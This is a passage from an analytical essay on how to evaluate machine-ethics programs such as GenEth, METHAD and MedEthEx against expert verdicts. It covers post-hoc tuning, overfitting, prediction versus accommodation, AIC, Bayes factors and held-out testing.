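| Is speeding to take a passenger to hospital | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 | Leave the driver in charge |
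| Is greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason | −1 / 1 | 2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | Take control |

If the description had contained only autonomy and the speed limit, with a single degree of speeding, both drivers would have had the same numbers, −1 / 1 and 1 / −1, but opposite verdicts. Either of GenEth's remedies would separate them. The ethicist could add the prevention of harm or distinguish speeding from greatly exceeding the limit, and the published codings do both.

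Both remedies fit the known verdicts perfectly, but they lead to different decisions about the next driver, who is greatly exceeding the limit on the way to hospital. If the ethicist had added only the finer speed scale, this driver would have the same description as the reckless one, and the car would take control. If the ethicist had added only the prevention of harm, the description would match that of the first hospital driver, and the car would leave the driver in charge.

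If a model's makers may always repair it by adding features, no single verdict can refute it. Every new case differs from all earlier ones in some respect, and the makers can add that respect as a feature and give it enough weight to produce the experts' verdict. The model would then fit whether or not it had captured the experts' standard, so the likelihood ratio of the fit is 1. The only verdicts the makers could not fit this way are opposite verdicts on two cases that are alike in every relevant respect, and then the ethicist can conclude that one of the verdicts was a mistake.

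Anderson and colleagues took a similar approach with MedEthEx. They wrote that the learned principle must be refined if a new case contradicts it, and that it "has been further verified" if nobody can find such a case. Under this policy, a disagreement counts against the current version of the principle but never against the claim that some principle of this kind describes what ethicists do.

Anderson and Anderson reasonably reply that finding the missing feature is the purpose of the exercise. They want ethicists to state explicitly what matters in a type of decision, and a pair of conflicting cases shows where the statement is incomplete. When ethicists disagree with one another, the same procedure can show whether they see different features, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. The method follows what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which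 a person moves back and forth between principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either to fit the other. Changing a principle after meeting a counterexample is accepted practice in philosophy.

The ethicist also has to recognise the new feature as morally relevant. A passenger's need for a hospital, unlike the day of the week, is a reason to leave a driver alone. This requirement rules out many otherwise possible changes to the model, but not enough to make the fit persuasive, because thoughtful people can nearly always find some relevant difference between two real situations.

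The reply successfully defends GenEth as a tool for discovery. To turn its output into evidence, users could count the changes that new cases require. If the first twenty cases in a field require eight new features and the next twenty require none, the features probably capture most of what the experts respond to. If each new case still needs its own feature, the program is storing verdicts. In the published driving example, six cases produced five features and a principle with five clauses, and six cases are too few to tell which of these is happening.

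Developers can also revise the test. After comparing GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists, Anderson and Anderson suggested that agreement could improve if they reworded the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. Rewording might remove misunderstandings, but it would also draw the ethicists' attention to the features that GenEth already uses.

### METHAD

In 2022, a team of medical ethicists and programmers published METHAD, a more ambitious medical-ethics program that advises on whether a treatment should go ahead. Most of its cases came from published casebooks and covered many types of dilemma, including consent by minors. A user enters twenty facts about a case, such as the likely gain in life expectancy, the risk of harm, the patient's ability to make decisions, and how well any advance directive fits the situation.

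METHAD is a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network in which each node stands for a named concept, such as autonomy or quality of life. It has 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. At each step, a node multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. The output node's final value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

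The developers chose which nodes to connect and used a *genetic algorithm* to set the weights. The algorithm starts with many random sets of weights and keeps the ones whose recommendations come closest to the known answers. It combines these into new sets, makes occasional random changes, and repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving.

The known answers came from the casebooks when these suggested a solution. Otherwise, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. Ethicists on the team had also advised on which concepts the network should include and how to connect them. Some of METHAD's agreement may therefore reflect one group's view of medical ethics, present in both the network and the answers.

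With only 69 cases, the developers used three-fold cross-validation. They split the cases three different ways, each time training on two thirds and testing on the remaining third. For each split they trained ten networks, because the genetic algorithm gives somewhat different results each time. When an output of 0.5 or more was counted as approval, METHAD agreed with the answers in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Its output differed from the answer by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in the test.

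The networks' error rate rose from 8% on the training cases to 25% on new ones. This gap is a sign of *overfitting*, which means matching accidents of the known verdicts in a way that makes a model less accurate on new cases. Overfitting is unsurprising in a model with 54 adjustable weights and about 46 training cases. A developer who reported only the fit to the training cases would have reported 92% agreement with the verdicts.

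METHAD had particular trouble with competent patients who refuse a very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. Its recommendations to treat them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the correct answers. The developers explained that METHAD had learned from many training cases to favour treatments with large benefits and few side effects, but had not learned that a patient's autonomy can override these considerations. Pontier and Hoorn had the same difficulty in Experiment 2 and added a rule to fix it. METHAD's developers instead added more variations of cases in which autonomy is decisive to the training data.

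This is also post-hoc tuning, since the developers saw a disagreement and changed the training data to remove it. The change is a sensible way to build a better adviser. But because cases of competent refusal prompted it, good results on those same cases provide little evidence about whether METHAD would handle another patient's refusal correctly. Testing that requires refusal cases that played no part in the change.

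The variations raise a second problem. From the start, METHAD's developers had enlarged their dataset with copies of cases in which they changed a single value, so that the algorithm could learn what difference that value makes. If an original is in the training set and its copy is in the test set, the network is tested on a case nearly identical to one it was trained on.

The procedure they describe would allow this. They balanced each division by type of case, so that consent by minors, for example, made up the same share of both sets. Balancing by type does not keep an original and its copies in the same set. If the 69 cases include the copies and each division is otherwise random, a test case with one close relative has a 68% chance (46 out of 68) of having that relative in the training set. With two relatives, the chance that at least one is there is about 90%.

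Such overlap would usually make the 75% too high, but not always. If the changed value in a copy reverses the right answer, that copy is a hard test, because a network that repeated the answer to the original would get it wrong. The usual precaution is to keep each original and all its copies on the same side of the split.

### Undisclosed choices and how to limit them

METHAD's developers published both their failure and their repair, so readers can take both into account. Readers often see only the final version. In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how much this can matter in psychology. They simulated experiments with no real effect and let an imaginary researcher choose between two outcome measures, add participants after looking at the results, drop one of three conditions, and decide whether to control for gender. A standard test should produce a false positive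 in 5% of such experiments. With all four choices available, the researcher could get a false positive in about 61% of them.

A value model that picks answers at random has a 1 in 64 chance of matching six two-option verdicts. If its makers try twenty unrelated versions and publish the best, the chance that at least one matches all six is 27%. Real versions resemble one another, which lowers this chance, but makers usually raise it by adjusting them towards the verdicts.

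The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argue that counting the versions someone tried is not enough. A researcher may run a single analysis, without intending to search for a good result, and still have made choices that would have been different with different data. Pontier and Hoorn may never have considered another version of their rule. But if the verdict on the religious patient had gone the other way, they could have published the program without the rule, and the reader has to allow for that unwritten version as well.

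The most direct remedy is to freeze the model before collecting the verdicts. Its makers fix the weights, the exceptions, the list of features and the instructions for coding. The coding instructions have to be fixed because a small change in the coding can reverse the model's answer even when the weights stay the same. The coders should work without knowing the verdicts. If the model then fails, its makers can improve it, but they should test the improved version on new cases.

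Makers can also register their analysis in advance by depositing a dated plan that they cannot later alter. For a value model, the plan would specify the cases, the experts, how to handle disagreement among the experts, what would justify leaving out a case, and what level of agreement would count as failure. A plan for a program like GenEth could allow new features but limit them, for example by specifying that more than two in the next twenty cases would count against the current description.

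Reporting every version takes the least effort, and makers can do it even when the verdicts are already known. Pontier and Hoorn come close, since readers can see from their article that the program scores five out of six without the extra rule and six with it. METHAD's developers could do the same by reporting the test score for each type of case before and after they added the variations on competent refusal.

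Registering a test plan does not stop a team from fitting its model to verdicts that are already published. Buchanan and Brock published their judgements of the six patients in 1989, so a team that registered a plan today to test a model on those patients could have read the judgements first. The plan would still prevent the team from dropping a case or changing the coding halfway through. To keep the verdicts from influencing the model, the team would have to ask experts about patients whom nobody has yet discussed in print.

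## Whether a prediction counts for more than a fit

Asking experts about new patients takes much more work than looking up published verdicts, so it matters whether the new verdicts would be better evidence. Suppose two teams publish the same medical-ethics program, with the weights and bonus rule that Pontier and Hoorn used. One team finished its program before any member had opened Buchanan and Brock's book, while the other worked with the book open. Both programs match all six verdicts, and they would give the same advice about a new patient if they received the same numbers. Most people would still trust the first team's program more.

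Philosophers of science call the blind team's success *prediction* and the open-book team's success *accommodation*. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens and Peirce among the view's supporters. William Whewell also supported it, holding that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not make much of them.

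### The argument and the objection to it

Applied to value models, the argument for prediction runs as follows.

1. Agreement with a verdict supports a model to the extent that the agreement is more probable if the model has captured the experts' standard than if it has not.
2. Makers who know a verdict, and can adjust the model until it gives that verdict, will reach agreement whether or not the model has captured the standard.
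3. Makers who do not know the verdict cannot adjust the model to it, so a model that has missed the standard will sometimes disagree.
4. Agreement with a predicted verdict therefore supports a model more than agreement with the same verdict when the makers used it to build the model.

The third premise holds much more for some verdicts than for others. Suppose the makers already have the bonus rule, allow weights between 0 and 1, and use five of the six verdicts to narrow the weights down. If the sixth verdict is the one on the frightened patient in case 1, every setting that matches the other five also matches it, so the prediction cannot fail. If it is the one on the cancer patient in case 5, 73% of the settings that match the other five also match it, so a correct prediction is only slightly surprising.

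Critics mostly attack the second premise. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason for it. He thought that this reason, added to the evidence, makes the hypothesis more credible, and that a correct guess made without such a reason gains no credibility from having come first.

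Colin Howson made the point with probabilities. In his example, two rival theories each have a 10% chance of being true. One predicts the observed result without adjustment. The other has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives that result. Once its supporters choose that value, both theories fit perfectly, but the adjusted version had only a 1% chance of being true to begin with. The theory that predicted the result is now ten times as probable as the adjusted one, whether the result was found before or after the theories were proposed.

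Howson also gave an example in which accommodation is plainly good evidence. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and finds that 30% of the draws are black. The hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black is based on these draws, and they support it very well.

Ronald Giere argued that facts built into a hypothesis cannot support it because they "had no chance of refuting" it. Howson answered that the content of the hypothesis is fixed and the experiment could have come out differently. The same is true of a finished value model. Its output for the religious patient in case 2 follows from arithmetic, and Buchanan and Brock could have contradicted it by giving the opposite verdict.

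Giere and Howson are talking about different things. The finished formula could have disagreed with the ethicists, but its makers would not have published it if it had, and whatever they published instead would probably have agreed. Whether the formula could have disagreed is the right question for someone who wants to know if these particular weights are right. Someone who has seen only the words "six out of six" should ask whether the makers would have published a formula that disagreed.

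The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Dellsén that accommodation has one advantage over prediction, because accommodated data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated. Buchanan and Brock wrote more than twenty years before the program existed, so they could not have adjusted their verdicts to fit it. An ethicist who judges new patients for a test could adjust theirs, unless the testers hide the model's answers until the ethicist has finished.

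### Worrall and Mayo on verdicts used to build a model

John Worrall also denies that the order of events matters in itself. He thinks it matters whether the makers needed the evidence to fix a free parameter. His usual example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of any particular light, such as the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can shine that light through two slits, measure the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. The bands support the claim that sodium light has this wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory. A later experiment with one slit also tests the theory itself, because the wavelength is already fixed.

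The virus patient in case 4 resembles the two-slit experiment. The ethicists' verdict on him shows that autonomy outweighs beneficence, but only to someone who already accepts weighted sums and the published codings. It gives no reason to accept either, because the makers could have given beneficence the larger weight if the ethicists had said "try again".

A theory can sometimes explain old evidence without any adjustable parameter. Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. If the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, this has to happen whenever one planet overtakes another. Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the centre, had to add extra circles to reproduce it. Worrall counts the backward motion as a prediction of Copernicus's theory, even though it was already known.

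The bonus rule is harder to classify. Pontier and Hoorn added it because of the religious patient, but Worrall asks whether they needed the verdict on that patient, not whether they used it. They could have reached the rule from the principle that a competent adult decides what happens to his own body, which Buchanan and Brock give as the reason for their verdict. If that principle has enough independent support, the verdict counts as a success for the rule, but not for the weighted sum, which gave the wrong answer on its own. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher's defence of prediction, once analysed, also gives no scientific importance to whether the theory or the evidence came first.

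Deborah Mayo emphasizes *severe tests*, which a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. She accepts that a hypothesis built from data will fit them whatever they are, but denies that it will therefore fit them whether or not it is true. For example, an average exam score calculated from a class's results is bound to fit those results. But a false average would not have fitted them, so the test is as severe as possible.

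Mayo objects to a different practice, searching through many hypotheses and reporting the ones that happen to fit. Her example is a study that compared a long list of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with a long list of later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to arise by chance. The same thing can happen with value models. Suppose the makers record twenty irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each of the six patients, such as whether he was born in an even-numbered month. If each answer is as likely to be yes as no, there is a 47% chance that at least one of these facts divides the patients exactly as the ethicists did.

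Mayo also allows researchers to discard some data after seeing the results. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to test Einstein's prediction of how far their light would bend. One set of photographs did not match his prediction, and the astronomers rejected it because they concluded that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo regards this as legitimate because the claim of damage passed a severe test of its own. Robert Hudson disputes whether the evidence for that claim was good enough. By Mayo's standard, a team could drop the depressed patient in case 6 if it had evidence that the case was flawed, and if that evidence would have counted just as much had the program agreed with the ethicists.

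### What a prediction reveals about the maker

Peter Lipton thinks that accommodation tempts people to fudge. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This saved the theory but fitted badly with everything else the chemists knew. A scientist who makes such a repair may honestly think it natural, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when they learn that a theory accommodated its evidence. Someone who predicts a result has had no chance to fudge the theory to match it.

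The bonus rule looks somewhat ad hoc. In a weighted sum, enough harm can outweigh any duty, but the rule in effect makes autonomy impossible to outweigh once its number reaches 1. If a coder raises the number for accepting the religious patient's refusal from 0.99 to 1, the total for that action jumps from −0.27 to 1.74, and the program's advice changes from trying again to accepting the refusal. Anyone can find this jump by reading the formula, without knowing when or why its makers added the rule. Nobody can find such repairs by reading a neural network with billions of weights, so we have to rely more on its record of correct predictions.

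Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. When a theorist picks a theory that gives the observed result, she may have designed it to do so, or she may have a reliable way of aiming at the truth. Designing the theory to fit would fully explain her success, so the success would give no evidence that her aim is good. If she did not design it to fit, good aim becomes the more likely explanation. White thinks prediction keeps some of this advantage even for an observer who knows everything the scientific community knows, because nobody can see directly how reliable their own methods are.

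Maher makes a similar argument with a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, repeats the results, and says that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. The chance of doing that by guessing is about 1 in 10³⁰, so the second person almost certainly has a method that works, and anyone betting on the last toss should follow her. Marc Lange replied with a case in which the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads, starting with tails. The person who only watched is then nearly as credible about the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern. For Lange, a successful prediction shows that something connects the results, so it adds little when people can already see the connection.

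These accounts suggest why someone might prefer the blind team even though the two programs are identical. Someone has to code the next patient, and that coding can determine the program's answer. If the blind team also coded the six patients without knowing the verdicts, its success is evidence that its members judge autonomy and harm much as ethicists do. The open-book team's members may judge them equally well, but their score doesn't show that they do.

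### Overfitting and the Akaike criterion

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the problem with accommodation to overfitting. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from the first part of a dataset and accurately predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers from all the data. The difference between their methods doesn't matter if Penny and Annie arrive at the same theory, or if a reader can calculate directly how well each theory balances fit against simplicity. But a reader who knows neither the theories nor the methods behind them should expect Penny's to do better on new data, because her success is evidence that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting.

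Sober and Malcolm Forster had already proposed a way to calculate that balance in 1994, using a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *L* is the probability that the model gives the data when its parameters have their best-fitting values, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter usually improves the fit, which lowers the score, but it also costs 2 points. Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, this score estimates without bias how accurately the fitted model will predict new data from the same source.

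Scoring a value model this way requires turning its answers into probabilities. Suppose the experts depart from the model's answer in a fraction *e* of cases, where *e* is fitted to the six verdicts. Without the bonus rule, the program has three adjustable quantities: two weights and *e*. It can match at most five verdicts, so *e* is 1/6 and *L* is (5/6)⁵ × 1/6, or 0.067. Its AIC is 6 + 5.4 = 11.4. With the rule, the size of the bonus is a fourth adjustable quantity. The program then matches all six verdicts, so *L* is 1 and the AIC is 8. AIC therefore favors including the rule, which improves the fit by 5.4 points and adds a penalty of 2.

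Coin-flipping has no adjustable quantities and gives the six verdicts a probability of 1/64, so its AIC is 8.3. With a perfect score and only four adjustable quantities, the program has an AIC only slightly better than that.

These numbers should not be taken literally, because AIC assumes enough data for the estimated parameters to scatter around their best values in roughly a bell curve. Six cases are too few for that, and a wide range of weights fits them equally well. *Model Selection* notes that statisticians have a corrected version for small datasets with many parameters. For *N* cases, the usual correction adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*N* − *k* − 1) to the score. This raises the program's score to 23.4 without the rule and 48 with it, so the program now does better without the rule, and both versions do far worse than the coin. With a fifth adjustable quantity, the correction would require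 dividing by zero.

AIC also assumes that new cases will come from the same source as the old ones. A hospital that used the program would have to assume that its patients resemble the ones Buchanan and Brock chose to write about.

After finding weights that match all six verdicts, the makers could declare those weights a fixed part of the model. The model would then have no adjustable quantities (*k* = 0) and a perfect fit, so its AIC would be 0, the best possible score. Every flexible family of models has a sub-family containing only its best-fitting member. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, conclude that AIC is reliable only if the researcher has a positive reason, independent of the current data, for including each model in the comparison. There is no such reason for the exact weights 0.74 and 0.52, but the principle that competent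 adults decide about their own bodies may provide one for the bonus rule.

With AIC, a reader no longer needs to know when the model's makers learned the verdicts, but still has to find out which models they had reason to consider independently of the verdicts.

### Averaging over the weights

AIC judges a flexible model by its best setting. A Bayesian comparison instead takes an average over all the settings, giving each one the probability it had before the verdicts came in:

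P(verdicts | model) = Σ P(verdicts | setting) × P(setting | model)

For weights that can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum. Dividing one model's result by another's gives a *Bayes factor*, which is a likelihood ratio for whole models. Flexibility lowers the average without any explicit penalty. A model's probabilities for the 64 patterns of verdicts must add up to 100%, so the more patterns it can produce, the less probability is left for each. This addresses Pitt and Myung's worry, in *When a good fit can be bad*, that a model in psychology can fit well because of features that have nothing to do with the process it is meant to describe.

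For the six patients, each setting of the weights either matches all the verdicts or does not, so the average is the share of settings that match. The figures below assume the published codings, the bonus rule and an autonomy weight of 1. They also assume a *uniform prior*, meaning that before the verdicts, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely for each of the other two weights. Where the makers claim an order for the weights, only settings in that order count.

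| Weights of non-maleficence and beneficence | Chance of matching all six verdicts | Bayes factor against coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance at values that match | 1 | 64 to 1 |
| Free, with non-maleficence larger, as Pontier and Hoorn claim | 7/32 | 14 to 1 |
| Free, in either order | 11/32 | 22 to 1 |
| Free, with beneficence larger | 15/32 | 30 to 1 |

A model's makers could claim the full 64 to 1 if they had committed to 0.74 and 0.52 before seeing any verdicts, but only 14 to 1 if they had committed just to the order.

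The verdicts are about twice as probable under the reversed order as under the claimed one, mainly because matching the verdict on the patient with the facial growth requires a beneficence weight above 0.5. The larger of two random weights exceeds 0.5 three times in four, and the smaller only one time in four. AIC scores the two orders equally because they have the same number of adjustable weights and both fit perfectly. But the evidence is weak enough that a reader who initially thought the claimed order three times as likely as the reverse would still favour it after seeing the verdicts, by 1.4 to 1.

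Other reasonable assumptions produce smaller Bayes factors. If each weight could have been anything from 0 to 2, in either order, the share of settings that match falls from 11/32 to 3/32, and the Bayes factor falls from 22 to 6. If the makers initially thought they were as likely to leave out the bonus rule as to include it, the 14 to 1 becomes 7 to 1, because no setting matches without the rule.

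Coin-flipping is also a weak alternative to test against, since nobody believes that ethicists decide at random. A better alternative is a random pick from the 14 reasonable patterns, those that treat the six patients consistently. Against that alternative, weights fixed in advance have a Bayes factor of 14, and weights free within the claimed order have a factor of about 3. A reader who began with even odds between the random pick and the program with free weights would end up only about 75% confident in the program, despite its perfect score.

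Keynes could accept all of these calculations, because none of them depends on when anyone learned the verdicts. But they need a prior that the verdicts did not influence, and makers who have read the verdicts may no longer be able to say honestly what their prior would have been. They could report a prior concentrated on 0.74 and 0.52 and claim the whole 64 to 1. A dated record of the weights, such as a preregistered plan, prevents this by showing what the makers had committed to before they read the verdicts.

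### Fitting moral theories to judgements about cases

Moral philosophers deliberately fit their principles to judgements about cases. In Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the two are bound to agree eventually, because anyone who found a mismatch would keep adjusting one or the other. On a strict predictivist view, the final agreement is therefore no evidence that the principles are right.

Williamson (2024), in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, argues that much of philosophy has an overfitting problem. The second chapter (circulated in draft as *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, 2023) describes a scientist who insists on matching every measurement. For any *n* points on a graph, some equation with *n* adjustable numbers passes exactly through all of them. At least one measurement is probably wrong, so the curve is wrong there too. When new measurements miss the curve, the scientist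 adds more adjustable numbers to fit them, and the new curve may look nothing like the old one. GenEth's users risk the same overfitting when they keep adding features.

Philosophers have far fewer data points than scientists, but Williamson thinks it is rash to assume that all the standard verdicts are correct. Even if each of sixty verdicts independently had a 95% chance of being right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was wrong. Yet philosophers often treat a single widely shared verdict as enough to refute a theory. Williamson calls this method *error-fragile*, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because one mistake can permanently eliminate a true theory. He recommends simpler theories that fit less closely, because a mistaken verdict stands out when a theory has little room to adjust but goes unnoticed when the theory is flexible enough to fit it.

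The six medical cases show both the appeal of this advice and its difficulty. Without the bonus rule, the program matches five verdicts and misses the religious patient, so either the ethicists made an error or the program has a fault. Pontier and Hoorn treated the mismatch as a fault and added the rule. Few judgements in medical ethics are as secure as the judgement that a competent adult has the right to refuse treatment, and a method that dismissed this verdict to keep the formula simple would be a bad method. The makers can use the outlier to find the disagreement, but they need other evidence about the verdict's reliability to decide which side is mistaken.

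In his doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead (2013) argues that moral judgements are less reliable than many people hope. He cites three kinds of evidence: past societies accepted practices that now seem absurd, psychologists have found that irrelevant factors influence people's intuitions, and philosophers have found deep inconsistencies among common moral convictions. He concludes that people should judge a moral theory by how it handles whole classes of cases, instead of rejecting it over a few counterexamples. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, he treats moral philosophy as a form of Bayesian curve fitting, in which people should give less weight to fitting their intuitions the more biased they expect those intuitions to be.

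The error rate we assume for people's judgements can determine which theory ends up more probable. Suppose a simple theory is initially ten times as probable as a complicated one, but disagrees with people's judgements in two cases where the complicated theory agrees with them. If people judge such cases correctly 95% of the time, each case multiplies the odds in favour of the complicated theory by 19, so the final odds are 36 to 1 in its favour. If they judge correctly only 70% of the time, each case multiplies those odds by about 2.3, and the final odds still favour the simple theory by 1.8 to 1.

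Beckstead's main conclusion is that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. He calls this view very contrarian and acknowledges that he has to explain how people could be so wrong, so he needs them to distrust their intuitions to some extent. That need does not weaken his evidence about intuitions, but the same evidence could help defend almost any theory that conflicts with common judgement, including theories he would reject.

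Frances Kamm, one of the best-known defenders of arguing from cases, gives nearly the opposite advice. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she tells philosophers not to dismiss a judgement about a case as an error just because it conflicts with a simple principle. They should assume that a different principle can account for all their judgements, and keep looking for it. That principle must express something that matters morally, not merely sort the cases correctly. Her approach makes sense if careful judgements about cases are very reliable and morality is complicated. AIC gives no reason to doubt that morality is complicated. It penalises extra parameters to guard against fitting noise in the data, and it can still favour a complicated model if the truth is complicated and there are enough cases.

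In 1979 Norman Daniels defended what he called *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which principles must fit moral judgements and also have support from background theories, for instance about what a person is or what morality is for. These theories must draw on at least some moral judgements other than the ones the principles were meant to fit, so that the same judgements don't count twice. This requirement tests the principles somewhat as a prediction would, because the background theories could have failed to support them. In the medical cases, a well-supported theory of why people should control their own bodies could support the bonus rule, provided that its supporters did not derive the theory from cases like that of the religious patient.

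Williamson also wants philosophers to keep using imagined cases. He points out that scientists do not abandon experiments because some measurements are wrong, and he calls for better controls on thought experiments. He also cites studies in which professional philosophers and laypeople mostly gave the same verdicts, once the researchers had checked that everyone understood the scenario. So the standard verdicts are probably not just the habits of a small profession.

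Widespread agreement does not rule out shared mistakes, however. Williamson thinks that everyone relies on *heuristics*, quick rules of judgement that usually work but sometimes mislead, and that the resulting errors recur however carefully people think. Greco (2025), in a review of Williamson's book, describes its case studies as coming from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language. But Williamson also counts the weighing of reasons as a heuristic, and a program that adds up weighted duties is a formal version of it. If ethicists share such an error, a program fitted to their old verdicts could predict their new ones correctly and repeat the error every time.

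## Held-out cases and whether they are independent of the training cases

If a value model's held-out cases come from the same source as the cases it will be used on, the share it gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on those later cases. This holds only the first time the makers test the model on them, because if they change the model after seeing the result, the held-out cases have become training cases.

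Holding cases back is expensive when there are few of them. Cross-validation, which METHAD's developers used with three groups of cases, lets every case serve for both training and testing. The estimated accuracy is

(1/*N*) Σ [*f*₋ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

where *N* is the number of cases, *x*ᵢ is the description of case *i*, *y*ᵢ is the expert's verdict on it, and *f*₋ᵢ is the model fitted without the group that contains case *i*. The bracket is 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 otherwise. With as many groups as cases, the method is called *leave-one-out*.

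Cross-validation gives misleading results if the makers use the verdicts to make some decision before they divide the cases. Pontier and Hoorn's six patients show how much this can change the score. We can test their program on each patient in turn, keeping their bonus rule throughout and picking weights at random, between 0 and 1, from those that match the other five verdicts. The program always gets patients 1, 3 and 4 right, the religious patient right 92% of the time, and each of the last two right 73% of the time, for an average of 5.4 out of 6. But if Pontier and Hoorn had held out the religious patient, they would have had no reason to write the rule. The program would then have got him wrong, and the average would have been about 4.5.

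Held-out cases can be uninformative even when none of them appear in the training set. If the verdict on a held-out case already follows from the verdicts on the training cases, any sensible model will get it right, including one that hasn't learned the experts' standard.

### MedEthEx and its fourteen remaining cases

MedEthEx covers a dilemma in which a patient refuses treatment. The refusal may lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm. The patient may lose no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit, and the refusal may or may not be fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, and the principle it learned gave the right answer in the other 14. They considered this support for their approach to computing ethics.

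Each clause of the program's principle compares two actions duty by duty and prefers the first if its advantage on every duty reaches some minimum. One clause requires an advantage of at least 1 on avoiding harm, allows a disadvantage of up to 2 on autonomy, and sets no condition on benefit. An action that meets these minimums in one case also meets them in any case where its advantages are at least as large. A verdict in one case therefore applies to every case where the reasons for it are at least as strong, as in the constraint on reasonable answers to the six medical cases.

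The counts that follow are original to this report. One training case is the religious patient, who faces severe harm and a large loss of benefit, and whose fully autonomous refusal the worker should accept. The other eight cases with fully autonomous refusals have less at stake, so all eight answers follow from his. The nine cases with less autonomous refusals look like this:

| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
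|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept (follows) | Accept (training case) | Try again (training case) |
| Some harm | Open | Try again (training case) | Try again (follows) |
| Severe harm | Open | Try again (follows) | Try again (follows) |

Four more answers can be deduced here, so 12 of the 14 held-out answers were settled before the test began. The other two were for the cases with harm but no lost benefit. They allow three patterns of answers, because a worker who should try again when there is some harm should also try again when the harm is severe.

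This ordering allows 175 sets of answers to the 18 cases. (Percy MacMahon's formula for the number of ways to stack cubes in the corner of a 3 × 3 × 2 box gives this count.) The four training verdicts eliminate all but three. A program that picked one of those three at random would match the experts on all 14 held-out cases one time in three, so the perfect score has a likelihood ratio of at most 3 against such a program. Against a program that tossed a coin for each case, the ratio could be as high as 16,384.

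Even 3 is a generous estimate of the ratio. One of the three remaining options is for the worker to accept both open refusals, including one that rests on a false rumour and will lead to severe harm. Few ethicists would defend that option, and without it the ratio is at most 2.

Patients who fit the open cases are hard to imagine. One might be someone who was bitten by a rabid dog, still feels well, and refuses the vaccine because of a rumour. The vaccine would prevent severe harm without improving his current life. But Anderson and colleagues coded the religious patient's probable death as both severe harm and a large loss of benefit. Coding the dog bite the same way would put it in the bottom right of the table, where the answer already follows.

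The choice of training cases also matters. If the program had trained on a patient facing some harm and no lost benefit, instead of on the cancer patient, all 14 remaining answers would have followed and a perfect score would have been certain. Cross-validation would not have helped much. If the makers had all 18 verdicts and left out one case at a time, 14 of the 18 answers would follow from the other 17. A procedure that used nothing from medical ethics except the ordering, and guessed at random in the other four cases, would average 16 out of 18, or 89%.

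MedEthEx does show that a program needs very little training to handle this dilemma, because nearly all the answers follow from the ordering and the four verdicts. That is useful to know, but it is a fact more about the dilemma than about the program.

### GenEth's Ethical Turing Test

To test their program GenEth, Anderson and Anderson had five outside ethicists each answer 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of decision: when to remind a patient to take medication, whether to accept a refusal of treatment, how to conduct a search and rescue, and when a car should take control from its driver. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. Anderson and Anderson called this an Ethical Turing Test, although it counted matching verdicts and nobody judged whose answers were better.

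Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases. The project's own ethicist, one of the five, agreed with the program every time. Anderson and Anderson call this unsurprising for the training cases and reassuring for the others. The four outside ethicists disagreed with the program 3, 3, 4 and 7 times, so they agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

An outsider's answer to a training question shows whether the outsider shares the verdict that the program was trained on. Only the 11 other questions could show whether the program extends those verdicts correctly to new cases. The totals in the article's text combine both kinds of question, so agreement on the held-out questions could be anywhere from 69% (38 out of 55), if all 17 disagreements fell there, to 100%, if none did.

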